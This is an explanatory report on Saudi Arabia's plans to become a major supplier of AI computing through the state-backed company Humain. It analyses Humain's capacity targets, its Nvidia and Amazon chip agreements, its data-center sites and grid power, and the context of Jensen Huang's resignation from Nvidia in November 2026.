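# Saudi Arabia's data-center plans and the November 2026 upheaval at Nvidia

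## What Saudi Arabia wants to build, and why it needs Nvidia

Saudi Arabia is trying to become one of the world's major suppliers of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly through Humain, a state-backed company. Humain buys AI chips, develops data centers to house them, and sells the computing power to customers in the kingdom and abroad. Most of the chips it plans to use come from Nvidia, the American company whose processors run much of the world's AI. Nvidia needs the US government's permission to ship its advanced chips to Saudi Arabia.

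### Chips and megawatts

The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT, 2026) defines AI data centers as purpose-built facilities with the storage, computing and networking needed to train and run AI models at scale. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well. Running a model, called inference, means using it to answer users' requests. An ordinary data center, by contrast, mostly stores and passes on information such as bank records, email and web pages. Marc Domenech, an Nvidia vice president, drew this contrast in Arab News' *AI factories will power Saudi Arabia's next phase of digital transformation* (2026). Nvidia calls the newer kind an "AI factory".

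AI data centers differ from ordinary ones in their chips. A conventional processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units working at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, which requires much the same calculation for every point on the screen. GPUs also suit neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because these consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another. The largest models are too big for a single GPU, so operators wire thousands of them together.

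Purchase orders and US export licenses give a data center's size as a number of chips. Utilities and builders measure it by power, usually by IT load, which is the electricity the computing equipment draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). They use power because, according to IT Business Net's newswire article *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), neither floor area nor the number of servers determines a data center's capacity, and no capacity exists until a utility connects firm power.

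Chip counts and megawatts can be roughly converted into each other. Humain's first planned plant was to have 18,000 Nvidia chips and 50 MW of power, according to *Humain to bankroll AI startups with $10bn fund* (Kumar, 2025). That is about 2.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the memory, ordinary processors and network equipment around it. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes an October 2026 plan for around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW, or up to about 3.1 kilowatts each. The ratio changes with each chip generation, and announcements often don't specify whether the megawatts include cooling. A site's power and chips may also arrive at different times.

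### Humain and its owners

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced the creation of Humain, which he chairs, on May 12, 2025, the day before President Donald Trump's visit to Riyadh. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, spoke at an investment forum in the city the same week. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he was "so delighted to be here to help celebrate the grand opening".

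Humain was formed by merging existing Saudi AI businesses, including one from Aramco, the state oil company, according to Semafor, a news site with a Gulf edition. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that founded Humain, later added another, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, according to Aramco's announcement of preliminary terms for buying a stake in Humain. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, is a Jordanian-American technologist who ran Aramco's digital subsidiary before taking over Humain in May 2025, according to Milken Institute's *Tareq Amin*.

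PIF owned all of Humain until November 1, 2026, when it and Aramco announced that Aramco had completed its purchase of 49%. PIF keeps the other 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reported that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing assets of its own. Because the Saudi state controls both shareholders, the sale spread the cost between them without reducing the government's control of Humain.

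Amin told Martin (2026), in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, that Humain has two lines of business. It builds data centers to order for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, which then buy the GPUs themselves. It also runs AI models on its own equipment and charges for access. So some of the Nvidia chips that end up in Saudi Arabia will belong to the hyperscalers rather than to Humain.

### The targets, and which of them still hold

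Humain has published several capacity targets in eighteen months, and they do not all measure the same thing. The earliest came with the Nvidia partnership of May 13, 2025. NVIDIA (2025) announced up to 500 MW over five years, with "several hundred thousand" of its GPUs. This was the size of one supplier's agreement and never a ceiling for the company. (It was also loose. At the ratio of the first plant, 500 MW would hold about 180,000 chips.)

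Two weeks later Amin told the Financial Times that the whole company planned to reach 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, at a cost of $77 billion in current prices, according to Kumar. Later reports varied slightly. In June 2025 Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* attributed targets of 1.9 GW and 6 GW to a joint venture with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. By August Semafor was again describing the figures as Humain's own plans. In October Saba and Ramadan (2025) reported a plan for about 6 GW.

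Humain also set goals for its share of the world market. In May 2025 the aim was 7% of global model training by 2030, according to Arab News' *PIF's HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025). By November it was 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would put Humain third, behind the United States and China, according to Kahn's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (2025). The second goal is broader, since it covers running models as well as training them. If the 6% and the 6.6 GW refer to the same data centers, Humain was assuming a world total of about 110 GW in 2034. If other countries build enough to push the total higher, 6.6 GW will be less than 6%.

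In September 2026, Amin told Martin that "what we've declared is a build towards 3 gigawatts" and that he was not raising the target yet. Two days after that interview appeared, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) still gave the targets as 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. In November, a joint statement from PIF and Aramco committed Humain to 3 GW by 2030. That figure takes precedence over 1.9 GW because the statement is the most recent and comes from Humain's owners, although no one seems to have announced the change.

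| Target | First reported | What it counts | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW over five years | May 2025 | Sites with Nvidia chips | Not withdrawn, but later Nvidia plans are larger |
| 1.9 GW by 2030 | May 2025 | All Humain data centers | Replaced by 3 GW |
| 3 GW by 2030 | September 2026 | All Humain data centers | In force |
| 6.6 GW by 2034 (sometimes "6 GW") | May 2025 | All Humain data centers | In force; repeated in September 2026 |
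| 7% of global model training by 2030 | May 2025 | Share of world training | Apparently dropped in favor of the 6% goal |
| 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034 | November 2025 | Share of world AI computing | Not withdrawn; an ambition more than a building plan |

These plans start from a low base. All the data centers in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures in Hancock's September article. The total in 2021 was 68 MW. The kingdom therefore added about 400 MW in a little over four years, and Humain alone would now have to add more than 600 MW a year until the end of 2030.

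The official numbers are also hard to reconcile. IT Business Net lists a national target of 1.5 GW by 2030, half of the 3 GW Humain says it will build by itself. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal expects only 1 GW for the whole country by then, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*. It is safest to read Humain's figure as a statement of intent.

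### The case for computing in the desert

Saudi Arabia's case for building data centers starts with cheap electricity. Oxford Economics puts industrial tariffs in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at about $0.05 to $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, between a fifth and a seventh of the average British tariff, and attributes the difference partly to subsidies and large new solar farms. A 100 MW data center running at full power for a year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $53 million at six cents per kilowatt-hour and roughly $260 million to $370 million at British prices.

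Land is plentiful too, and permits come quickly. Kahn reported that Saudi officials believe these advantages let the kingdom serve AI software for 30% less than it would cost in the United States. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from the seller. American industrial users also pay far less for power than British ones, and the chips, the largest expense, are no cheaper in Riyadh than in Texas.

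Data centers in Saudi Arabia can also serve customers in countries such as India or Germany. Requests and answers travel by cable, and for most uses a delay of a fraction of a second does not matter. Kahn describes the kingdom's fiber links to other countries as robust. Anurita Joshi, an executive at the Riyadh data center developer DataVolt, made the same point about the kingdom's undersea cables in w.media's *New skills required to manage high-density AI deployments*.

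Saudi Arabia's wish for income from sources other than oil underlies the cost argument. Barakat's market study for S&P Global describes the data centers as part of Vision 2030, the government's program for diversifying the economy. The project also has a political motive. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) in the week of Humain's launch called it a geopolitical move, in line with Saudi hopes of leading the Arab world.

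*Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (Arab News, 2026) reports that DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, expects Saudi Arabia to be among the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, as it is now of crude oil. DataVolt has broken ground on a 100 MW site at NEOM, the new development zone on the Red Sea, that will serve only foreign demand. In September, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company planned to finish the site within 13 months.

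Saudi Arabia owns its oil, which weakens the comparison. To export computing, it must import the chips, the most valuable part of the product, and replace them every few years as better ones appear. The business is more like the aluminum smelters elsewhere in the Gulf, which import their raw material and process it with cheap power.

### Who will buy it, and who will run it

Skeptics doubt that Saudi Arabia will have enough customers or skilled people for its data centers. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, relayed a Bloomberg warning that the kingdom could end up with underused AI infrastructure, as China did. Bloomberg's reasoning was that the kingdom is short of local scientists, entrepreneurs and skilled AI workers, and that a state company directing everything from the top would struggle to fix the shortage.

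Amin says of demand, "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed." He said much the same in 2025, when the capacity was small. Semafor reported at the time that Humain had secured the power for one 100 MW data center, due in 2026. Selling out the first few hundred megawatts is good evidence that customers exist at the current scale, but rather weak evidence that there will be enough for 3 GW. Amin's own conduct also suggests that demand at that scale isn't assured. He told Martin that he could build faster but prefers to keep construction in step with signed customers, because lenders first ask who the buyer is.

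Alvarez & Marsal is more hopeful, according to Hancock's summary. Its analysts count 12 watts of data center capacity per person in Saudi Arabia, compared with around 50 in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They expect demand from government offices that must keep their data in the country and from hyperscalers that would rather lease than build. The low Saudi figure may mean there is room to grow, or just that demand is weaker.

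War has since given foreign customers another reason to hesitate. In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon had to move its customers' work to other regions.

The shortage of staff is a bigger problem for building leading AI models than for renting out machines. Renting out machines requires technicians, electricians and network engineers, whom a country can train or hire within a few years. DataVolt has started a course to train them, and Nvidia promised in 2025 to help train thousands of Saudis. Building leading models requires researchers, and Amin concedes that Humain has too few researchers and too little computing power to do it. Humain used about 4,000 GPUs for Allam, its Arabic language model, while the leading American laboratories have hundreds of thousands. If local companies and universities cannot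 make much use of the new data centers, Humain will depend even more on foreign tenants.

### Why Nvidia

Those tenants are a large part of the reason for choosing Nvidia. Its chips were early and fast. Rivals also make fast chips, but Nvidia's software has been harder to copy. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a set of programming tools that let people use a GPU for general arithmetic instead of graphics. AI researchers adopted it, and the most widely used AI programming libraries developed around it. A company with years of code tuned for CUDA can switch to another maker's chips, but its engineers must then retest everything and rewrite the parts that determine speed. A data-center owner that wants to rent computing to such companies therefore does best to offer the chips they already use.

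Networking is another reason to buy from Nvidia. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they must exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, the leading maker of a fast type of network called InfiniBand, and it has since sold chips and network as one system. Humain's first order was for such a system, with 18,000 GB300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation on an InfiniBand network, and Nvidia's Omniverse simulation software was to be installed as well. A new company with few experienced engineers has an obvious reason to want one supplier responsible for the whole system.

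Nvidia has also brought Humain a customer. In November 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI agreed to take a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia equipped with Nvidia chips. Huang told investors that Nvidia's close partnership with xAI had allowed it "to bring that opportunity to Saudi Arabia". Nvidia is Humain's default supplier but not its only one, since Humain has signed agreements with AMD, Qualcomm and Groq too. But few chipmakers can bring a tenant along with the hardware, and this introduction came through Huang and his relationships with other executives.

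Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and within a week Hancock asked in Fortune whether the upheaval at Nvidia put the Gulf's AI plans in danger.

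## What Saudi Arabia has agreed to buy from Nvidia

Humain and Nvidia have announced chip plans in May 2025, November 2025 and October 2026. The largest figure in these plans, 600,000 chips, is more than a thousand times the number that Humain's Nvidia-based cloud appeared to be running in September 2026. Much of that gap is due to the wording of the announcements, few of which commit anyone to buy anything.

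Neither company has published a contract, so outsiders have to judge how firm each plan is from the companies' public descriptions. An order commits the seller to deliver particular goods and the buyer to pay for them. A framework agreement records what two companies intend to do together and leaves quantities, prices and dates to later contracts. Many of the Saudi figures also come with the words "up to", so a company that announces up to 500 MW could build only 50 without breaking a promise.

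### May 2025: 18,000 chips, with more to follow

The first phase of the May 2025 partnership was for 18,000 GB300 chips. The plans for later phases were much vaguer, with "several hundred thousand" GPUs and up to 500 MW to follow.

The GB300 combines Blackwell Ultra GPUs, an improved version of Blackwell, with Grace, a conventional processor that Nvidia also designs. Nvidia's main GB300 product is a rack, a tall cabinet holding 72 GPUs, with connections fast enough for them to work almost as one very large chip. Humain's 18,000 chips would fill 250 of these racks.

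*AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the 18,000 chips as an order, with deployment beginning in 2026. "Order" is probably the right word, although the public evidence for it is thin. Nvidia spoke of a "first phase of deployment" without giving a price or delivery date. It also included a warning, routine in forecasts by American listed companies, that such statements are "not guarantees of future performance".

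Later in 2025, Amin said he expected Humain's first two sites to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The article gave Nvidia's first batch as 18,000 Blackwell chips.

Beyond the 18,000 chips, the May plan gives only upper limits. Humain and Nvidia did not name a chip model for the later phases, which makes sense for a five-year plan because Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two. Without a named model, Humain could hardly have ordered those chips in 2025.

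In a second announcement on the same day as the Humain deal, NVIDIA (2025) said that it and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, would deploy up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs for the state's own use. Aramco's digital subsidiary was also to develop AI computing infrastructure, but Nvidia did not say how many chips this would involve.

### November 2025: 600,000 chips in two countries

HUMAIN (2025) announced a second set of plans on November 19, 2025, at an investment forum in Washington during the crown prince's visit. It said it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years. The new plan was larger than the one from May, had a shorter deadline, and was the first to include data centers in the United States.

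Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* presented the November figure as a revision of the May plan, so the 600,000 should not be added to the earlier "several hundred thousand". Humain did not say how many of the chips would go to each country. The split matters because chips that Humain installs in Texas or New York need no export license and add no computing capacity in the kingdom.

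Humain chose Global AI, which builds data centers in the United States, as its partner for the American part. Two weeks later, Global AI (2025) reported that its first GB300 racks had arrived at its own data center in New York, so those chips should not be counted as Saudi deliveries.

The 600,000 may not all be GPUs. Humain used that word in the summary of its announcement, but in the body it referred to 600,000 of Nvidia's "latest AI infrastructure technologies", which could also include conventional processors and network chips. Nvidia's large racks contain one conventional processor for every two GPUs, so if Humain counted both, the plan would come to 400,000 GPUs. The summary is probably right and the longer phrase just marketing language, but the number is not precise enough for planning a power station.

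The pace is a better reason to doubt the figure of 600,000 chips. Deploying that many in three years means installing nearly 17,000 a month until late 2028, and each month's total would almost equal the whole first phase of the May plan. Humain said it "plans to deploy" up to 600,000 chips but announced no order for that many.

In November, Humain described xAI as its partner in launching the same 18,000 GB300s as in May, which would form the first cluster of the two companies' planned data centers in the kingdom. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* called the xAI deal a framework agreement. At that point, Humain probably had an order for the chips, but only a provisional agreement with the company that was to use them.

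### The Amazon agreement

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, made its own agreement with Humain on the same day for a data center in Riyadh that the companies call an "AI Zone". Humain said AWS would deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs there, and Fortune (2025) also reported 150,000 Nvidia chips.

Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) instead describes the 150,000 as "AI accelerators", a general name for chips that speed up AI calculations, and includes both Nvidia GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium AI chips in the total. Both announcements list the same Humain spokeswoman as the contact, so the mismatch is unlikely to come from different press offices.

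Amazon's version is more credible. Amazon has its own chip to promote, but it will run the equipment and should know what it plans to install. Ten months later, the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) described the same mix of Trainium and Nvidia chips in *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Neither company has published the split, so Nvidia's share is known only to be more than zero and less than 150,000.

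The agreement is another plan with an upper limit, and it may not be a Saudi purchase. The two companies said they would "provide, deploy and manage" the accelerators but did not say who would pay for them. Hyperscalers buy their own GPUs when Humain builds for them, so Amazon could well be Nvidia's customer.

### October 2026: 27,000 chips in two generations

The October 2026 plan, for up to 84 MW and about 27,000 GPUs, is much smaller and much more detailed. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) first reported that 50 MW of it was for an American customer, which the newspaper did not name. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives both the newspaper's breakdown and Humain's statement.

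The first part is 14 MW of HGX B300 systems, or about 6,000 GPUs, with deployment starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. The B300 is a Blackwell Ultra chip, like the GPUs in the GB300, but the HGX version puts eight in a fairly ordinary server. Six thousand GPUs would fill 750 of these servers. Eight GPUs are enough for most companies that want to run a model or adapt one to their own data, so this format suits a cloud with many medium-sized customers.

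The remaining 70 MW would power about 21,000 GPUs from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The unnamed American customer would take 50 MW, with a target date of June 2027. Humain's own cloud would take 20 MW in July or August 2027. If both use the same systems, the American customer would get about 15,000 GPUs and Humain's cloud about 6,000.

The customer could be Amazon, whose AI Zone is also planned to have up to 50 MW, according to the Saudi ministry. But the matching number may be a coincidence, since the ministry's deadline for the zone is 2028 and part of it will run on Trainium chips.

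Both Vera Rubin projects were still subject to final agreements and deployment plans when The National reported them on October 22, three weeks before Huang resigned. Neither side seems to have announced a signing by early December. As reported, that condition did not apply to the 6,000 HGX B300 chips. Their deployment was due to start within weeks, which usually means the chips have been ordered. But Humain gave no contract value or financing terms, so the order is an inference.

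Humain also did not say whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier targets or adds to them. When it announced its cloud service in September, seven weeks earlier, the cloud had 1.1 MW in operation and was to grow to 35.1 MW by 2027, according to Ismail (2026) in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*. That increase of 34 MW equals October's 14 MW and 20 MW combined, so Humain had almost certainly announced those already, and only the American customer's 50 MW was new.

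It is still unknown whether the 84 MW counts toward the 500 MW planned in May 2025 or the 600,000 chips planned in November 2025. It probably does, since those plans were supposed to cover Humain's Nvidia purchases for years ahead. If so, the October plan would supply about a sixth of the 500 MW and less than a twentieth of the 600,000 chips.

### From chips to megawatts

The October plan also gives both chip counts and power for two generations of chips. It lists 14 MW for 6,000 HGX B300 GPUs, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip, and 70 MW for 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, or 3.3 kilowatts per chip. Humain's first planned plant falls between them, at 2.8 kilowatts per chip.

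These rates are well above the power a GPU draws by itself, which Nvidia puts at up to 1.4 kilowatts for a Blackwell Ultra chip. The rest goes to the equipment around the GPU. HPE (2026), a server maker, sells a Vera Rubin rack that holds 72 GPUs, 36 conventional processors, the links that join the GPUs, and further chips that move data in and out. At 3.3 kilowatts per GPU, one such rack accounts for about 240 kilowatts.

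Both rates are approximate because Humain rounded its chip counts. It also described the 84 MW as a maximum, so the sites may have some spare power. If the megawatts include cooling, the computing equipment needs less power than the rates suggest. The rates are still accurate enough to show which of the announced numbers are consistent with each other.

At these rates, the 18,000 GB300s need between 42 and 60 MW, so Humain has probably ordered enough chips for about a tenth of the 500 MW in the same announcement. News reports that mention the two figures together can give the impression that it has bought chips for all 500 MW.

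The 600,000 chips would need between 1.4 and 2 GW of power. Installing them all in Saudi Arabia would mean building three to four times the existing national capacity of 467 MW by late 2028. It would also have brought Humain close to its target at the time, 1.9 GW by 2030, about two years early. Humain would have done this with Nvidia chips alone, although it also had plans with other chipmakers. Either Humain intended to install a large share of the chips in the United States, or it never matched the number to its own construction plans.

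By the same calculation, the 150,000 accelerators in the Amazon agreement would need 350 to 500 MW if they were all Nvidia GPUs. In September 2026 the Saudi ministry said the AI Zone would have up to 50 MW by 2028, enough for 15,000 to 21,000 Nvidia GPUs if Amazon installs nothing else. Trainium chips use less power, but 150,000 of them would still need far more than 50 MW. Spread over 150,000 accelerators, 50 MW is 333 watts each, less than half of what Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can draw by itself. Amazon and Humain have therefore either postponed most of the 150,000 until after 2028 or dropped them without announcing it.

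The rows in the table overlap, so adding them up would count some chips more than once. The 18,000 GB300s, for instance, are part of the 500 MW and probably of the 600,000.

| Plan | Announced | Kind of commitment | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 GB300 chips for Humain, later linked to xAI | May 2025 | Probably an order; no contract published | 42 to 60 MW |
| "Several hundred thousand" GPUs for Humain over five years | May 2025 | Ceiling | Up to 500 MW, as announced |
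| Up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs for the Saudi Data and AI Authority | May 2025 | Ceiling | About 12 MW |
| Up to 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years | November 2025 | Ceiling | 1.4 to 2 GW |
| Up to 150,000 accelerators run by Amazon, Nvidia's share unknown | November 2025 | Ceiling | 350 to 500 MW if all were Nvidia's; up to 50 MW now planned by 2028 |
| About 6,000 HGX B300 chips for Humain's cloud | October 2026 | Probably an order; no contract published | 14 MW, as announced |
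| About 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, most for a US customer | October 2026 | Plan awaiting final agreements | 70 MW, as announced |

### What has arrived and what is running

Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reported that Amin announced the arrival of Humain's first Nvidia chips on LinkedIn on December 29, 2025. The public accounts give neither the number of chips nor the model. Amin added that his team would have everything running before the new year, about three days later, according to MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Receives Latest NVIDIA AI Chips to Power National AI Ambitions*. Engineers can install a few dozen servers in that time if the building is ready, but not 250 racks of GB300s, so the shipment was probably small.

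The next reliable figure is from September 1, 2026, when Humain's cloud had 1.1 MW in operation. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, that is about 470 GPUs, or some 60 servers. Humain has not published a count, and the true number could be a hundred or so higher or lower. Some or all of these GPUs may be the ones that arrived in December.

The Saudi Ministry of Commerce runs software on the cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Humain said that customers were using more than 90% of the cluster, and Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* took this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. But a few ministries and companies could fill 60 servers, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for tens of thousands of chips.

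The 470 are only part of Humain's computing power. It also has AMD and Qualcomm chips in service, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). Humain must also have got the roughly 4,000 GPUs behind Allam from another source, perhaps by renting them or by taking them over from the older state businesses it absorbed.

There seems to be no public report that the 18,000 GB300s have reached Saudi Arabia, a year and a half after Nvidia and Humain announced them. Humain's cloud uses HGX B300s, a different system, so it does not appear to be the first part of that order. The GB300s may have been delivered without an announcement, but Amin publicized a much smaller shipment within days. US permission is at most part of the explanation, since SceneNow reported that Washington had authorized exports to Humain in November 2025, under a cap equivalent to 35,000 Blackwell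 chips.

Installation of the 6,000 HGX B300s was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, so some may have been in Riyadh by early December. On November 8, Humain signed two loan agreements with the state's National Infrastructure Fund. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) listed buying GPUs among the uses of the loans. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) put the GPU loan at up to $293 million, for about 25 MW of IT load.

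At the October rates, 25 MW would power between 7,500 and 10,700 Nvidia chips, and the loan would provide $27,000 to $39,000 for each. That is probably less than the full cost of a chip and the equipment around it. The 25 MW matches neither the 14 MW nor the 20 MW that Humain plans for its cloud, so the loan may cover parts of both. Humain signed for the loan four days before Huang resigned.

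## Sites, electricity and money

Saudi Arabia still has few buildings with enough power and cooling for the chips Humain wants to install. Humain and its partners have announced several gigawatts of data centers. By late 2026, contractors were building, or had contracts to build, only a few hundred megawatts, and most of the money for the rest had not been secured.

### The sites

An announced data center may be no more than a joint statement by two companies. The next stage is a tender, in which contractors bid for the work. The construction contract, the building and the chips follow, in that order.

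On November 19, 2025, Elon Musk announced xAI's 500 MW data center, the largest project with a named tenant. Huang stood beside him at the investment forum in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Oladimeji (2025) noted in *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center* that the companies had not revealed a location. A year later, there still seems to be no public report of a location, a building contract or an opening date. The Saudi government has not dropped the project, since MCIT's investor brochure, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), quotes Musk as saying that "500 megawatts is just the beginning", but the quotation is not evidence of building work.

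Humain's largest project is a 6 GW campus. A contractor won the infrastructure work in September 2026, according to *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) in MEED, a Middle Eastern construction trade magazine. The award is on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which normally means that the contractor joins while the client is still designing the project and helps plan methods, timetable and cost. The firm price usually comes later. Campus infrastructure tends to mean roads, water and power lines rather than the data centers themselves. The campus would have about 13 times the capacity of all the kingdom's current data centers, and could hold nearly everything Humain hopes to build by 2034.

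The Al-Saad facility in Riyadh is smaller and further along. On October 16, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the engineering, procurement and construction contract at about $1 billion, with an option to expand the facility from 100 MW to 200 MW. That is $10 million per MW if the estimate covers only the first 100 MW. On October 6, MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026) reported that Hassan Allam Construction of Egypt and Sterling & Wilson of India had won another Humain contract in the city, worth about $200 million.

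The biggest signed construction contract seems to be Humain's with Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi technology contractor. Nexithon Technologies reports that Humain expanded the contract from 50 MW to 250 MW, and that it is worth more than SAR 8.77 billion ($2.3 billion). That is $9.4 million per MW, close to the Al-Saad price. Another firm, Edarat, has a $52.7 million contract to design and supervise the additional 200 MW.

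Humain and DataVolt have also started work at Oxagon, NEOM's industrial city on the Red Sea. Only 100 MW is under construction, but published figures for the project's size go up to 1.5 GW because they refer to different parts of the plan. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes the 100 MW as the first part of a 1.5 GW campus, while TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026) places it within a 360 MW data center, which Nexithon calls a first phase.

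The opening date at Oxagon is less certain. In their August 31 statement, the companies expected the 100 MW to enter service in 2028, according to Eastmoney's *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作 启动沙特AI数据中心建设* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. A week later DataVolt hoped to finish in 13 months, or around October 2027, which Martin described as an attempt to slash the development time of a $1 billion data center. Perhaps the first halls will open in late 2027 and the rest in 2028. 2028 is the better date to plan on, because both companies gave it and DataVolt's own date is openly ambitious.

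Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, may take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, half of the initial capacity, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026) reported that NEOM announced the agreement, a preliminary framework, on October 21. In the same week, Humain announced 50 MW of Vera Rubin chips for an unnamed American customer. This is probably a different deal, because Nebius isn't American and Nexithon expects Nebius's capacity to arrive in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027, several months after the American customer's chips.

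Amazon has two projects in the kingdom. The first is a cloud region, a group of data centers that will mostly run ordinary business software but will also give customers access to AI models. Amazon announced the region in March 2024 and plans to invest more than $5.3 billion in it. In 2026 the company said the region was on track to launch in December. It did not appear to have opened by early December. ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) reports that the region will have three availability zones, which are groups of data centers far enough apart that one accident should not disable every zone. The second project is the AI Zone in Riyadh, where Amazon and Humain plan a first stage of up to 50 MW by 2028.

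| Project | Place | Capacity | Partner | Stage in early December 2026 | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first two sites | Riyadh and Dammam | 100 MW each | – | Construction began in 2025; no report of a full opening | Originally early 2026 |
| xAI data center | Not announced | 500 MW | xAI | Framework agreement, November 2025 | No date announced |
| 6 GW campus | – | 6 GW | – | Infrastructure contractor appointed, September 2026 | – |
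| Al-Saad | Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | – | Tendered, October 2026 | – |
| MIS contract | – | 250 MW | Al Moammar Information Systems | Construction contract signed | – |
| Oxagon | NEOM | First 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW | DataVolt; Nebius as possible tenant | Under construction | 2028, perhaps partly in late 2027 |
| Amazon cloud region | Saudi Arabia | Announced as $5.3 billion, not in MW | Amazon alone | Nearly complete; no report of an opening | December 2026 |
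| Amazon AI Zone | Riyadh | First stage of up to 50 MW | Amazon | Announced | 2028 |

Humain has announced further ventures with no known building site. In January 2026, Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing* listed a joint venture with center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecom group stc, for 1 GW, starting with 250 MW. ServerNews reported that by September Humain also had a plan for 250 MW with Together AI, an American cloud company. Nexithon also lists a $3 billion campus with the data-center developer AirTrunk and a venture with AMD and Cisco for up to 1 GW by 2030.

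Adding these figures together would overstate the plans. Some agreements name a customer and others name a building, so the same megawatts may appear twice. The xAI data center, for example, could end up on the 6 GW campus. Humain holds more than 200 plots of land, according to Nexithon, so it has plenty of room for any of these projects.

### How a site gets its power

High-voltage lines carry electricity from power stations because they lose less energy than low-voltage ones. Large transformers at a substation near the data center lower the voltage, and smaller equipment on the site lowers it again for the servers. A developer who wants 100 MW therefore needs spare generation on the grid, spare capacity on the lines, and a substation near the site.

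A shortage of spare generating capacity does not seem to be the main problem. MCIT says the Saudi grid has 12.8 GW available. A 3 GW fleet of data centers would draw more than 3 GW from the grid, because that figure counts only IT load and leaves out cooling and electrical losses. The National Infrastructure Fund, the state lender behind Humain's November loans, asks for a power usage effectiveness (a site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment) of 1.4 or lower. At 1.4, 3 GW of IT load would draw 4.2 GW, about a third of the available capacity.

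But the 12.8 GW is spread across the whole grid, and spare power in one region is of little use to a site in another if the lines between them are full. The ministry also does not say whether the capacity is available on summer afternoons, when air conditioning pushes Saudi demand to its peak and data centers need the most cooling.

A developer applies to the grid company for a connection, and the company's engineers check whether the local network can carry the extra load. If it cannot, the company has to strengthen it before the data center can run at full power. *Saudi Arabia's data centre expansion*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and lenders to consider how much strengthening the local or regional network needs and how the grid company and developer will divide the cost. The Ministry of Energy and the Saudi Electricity Regulatory Authority set the rules.

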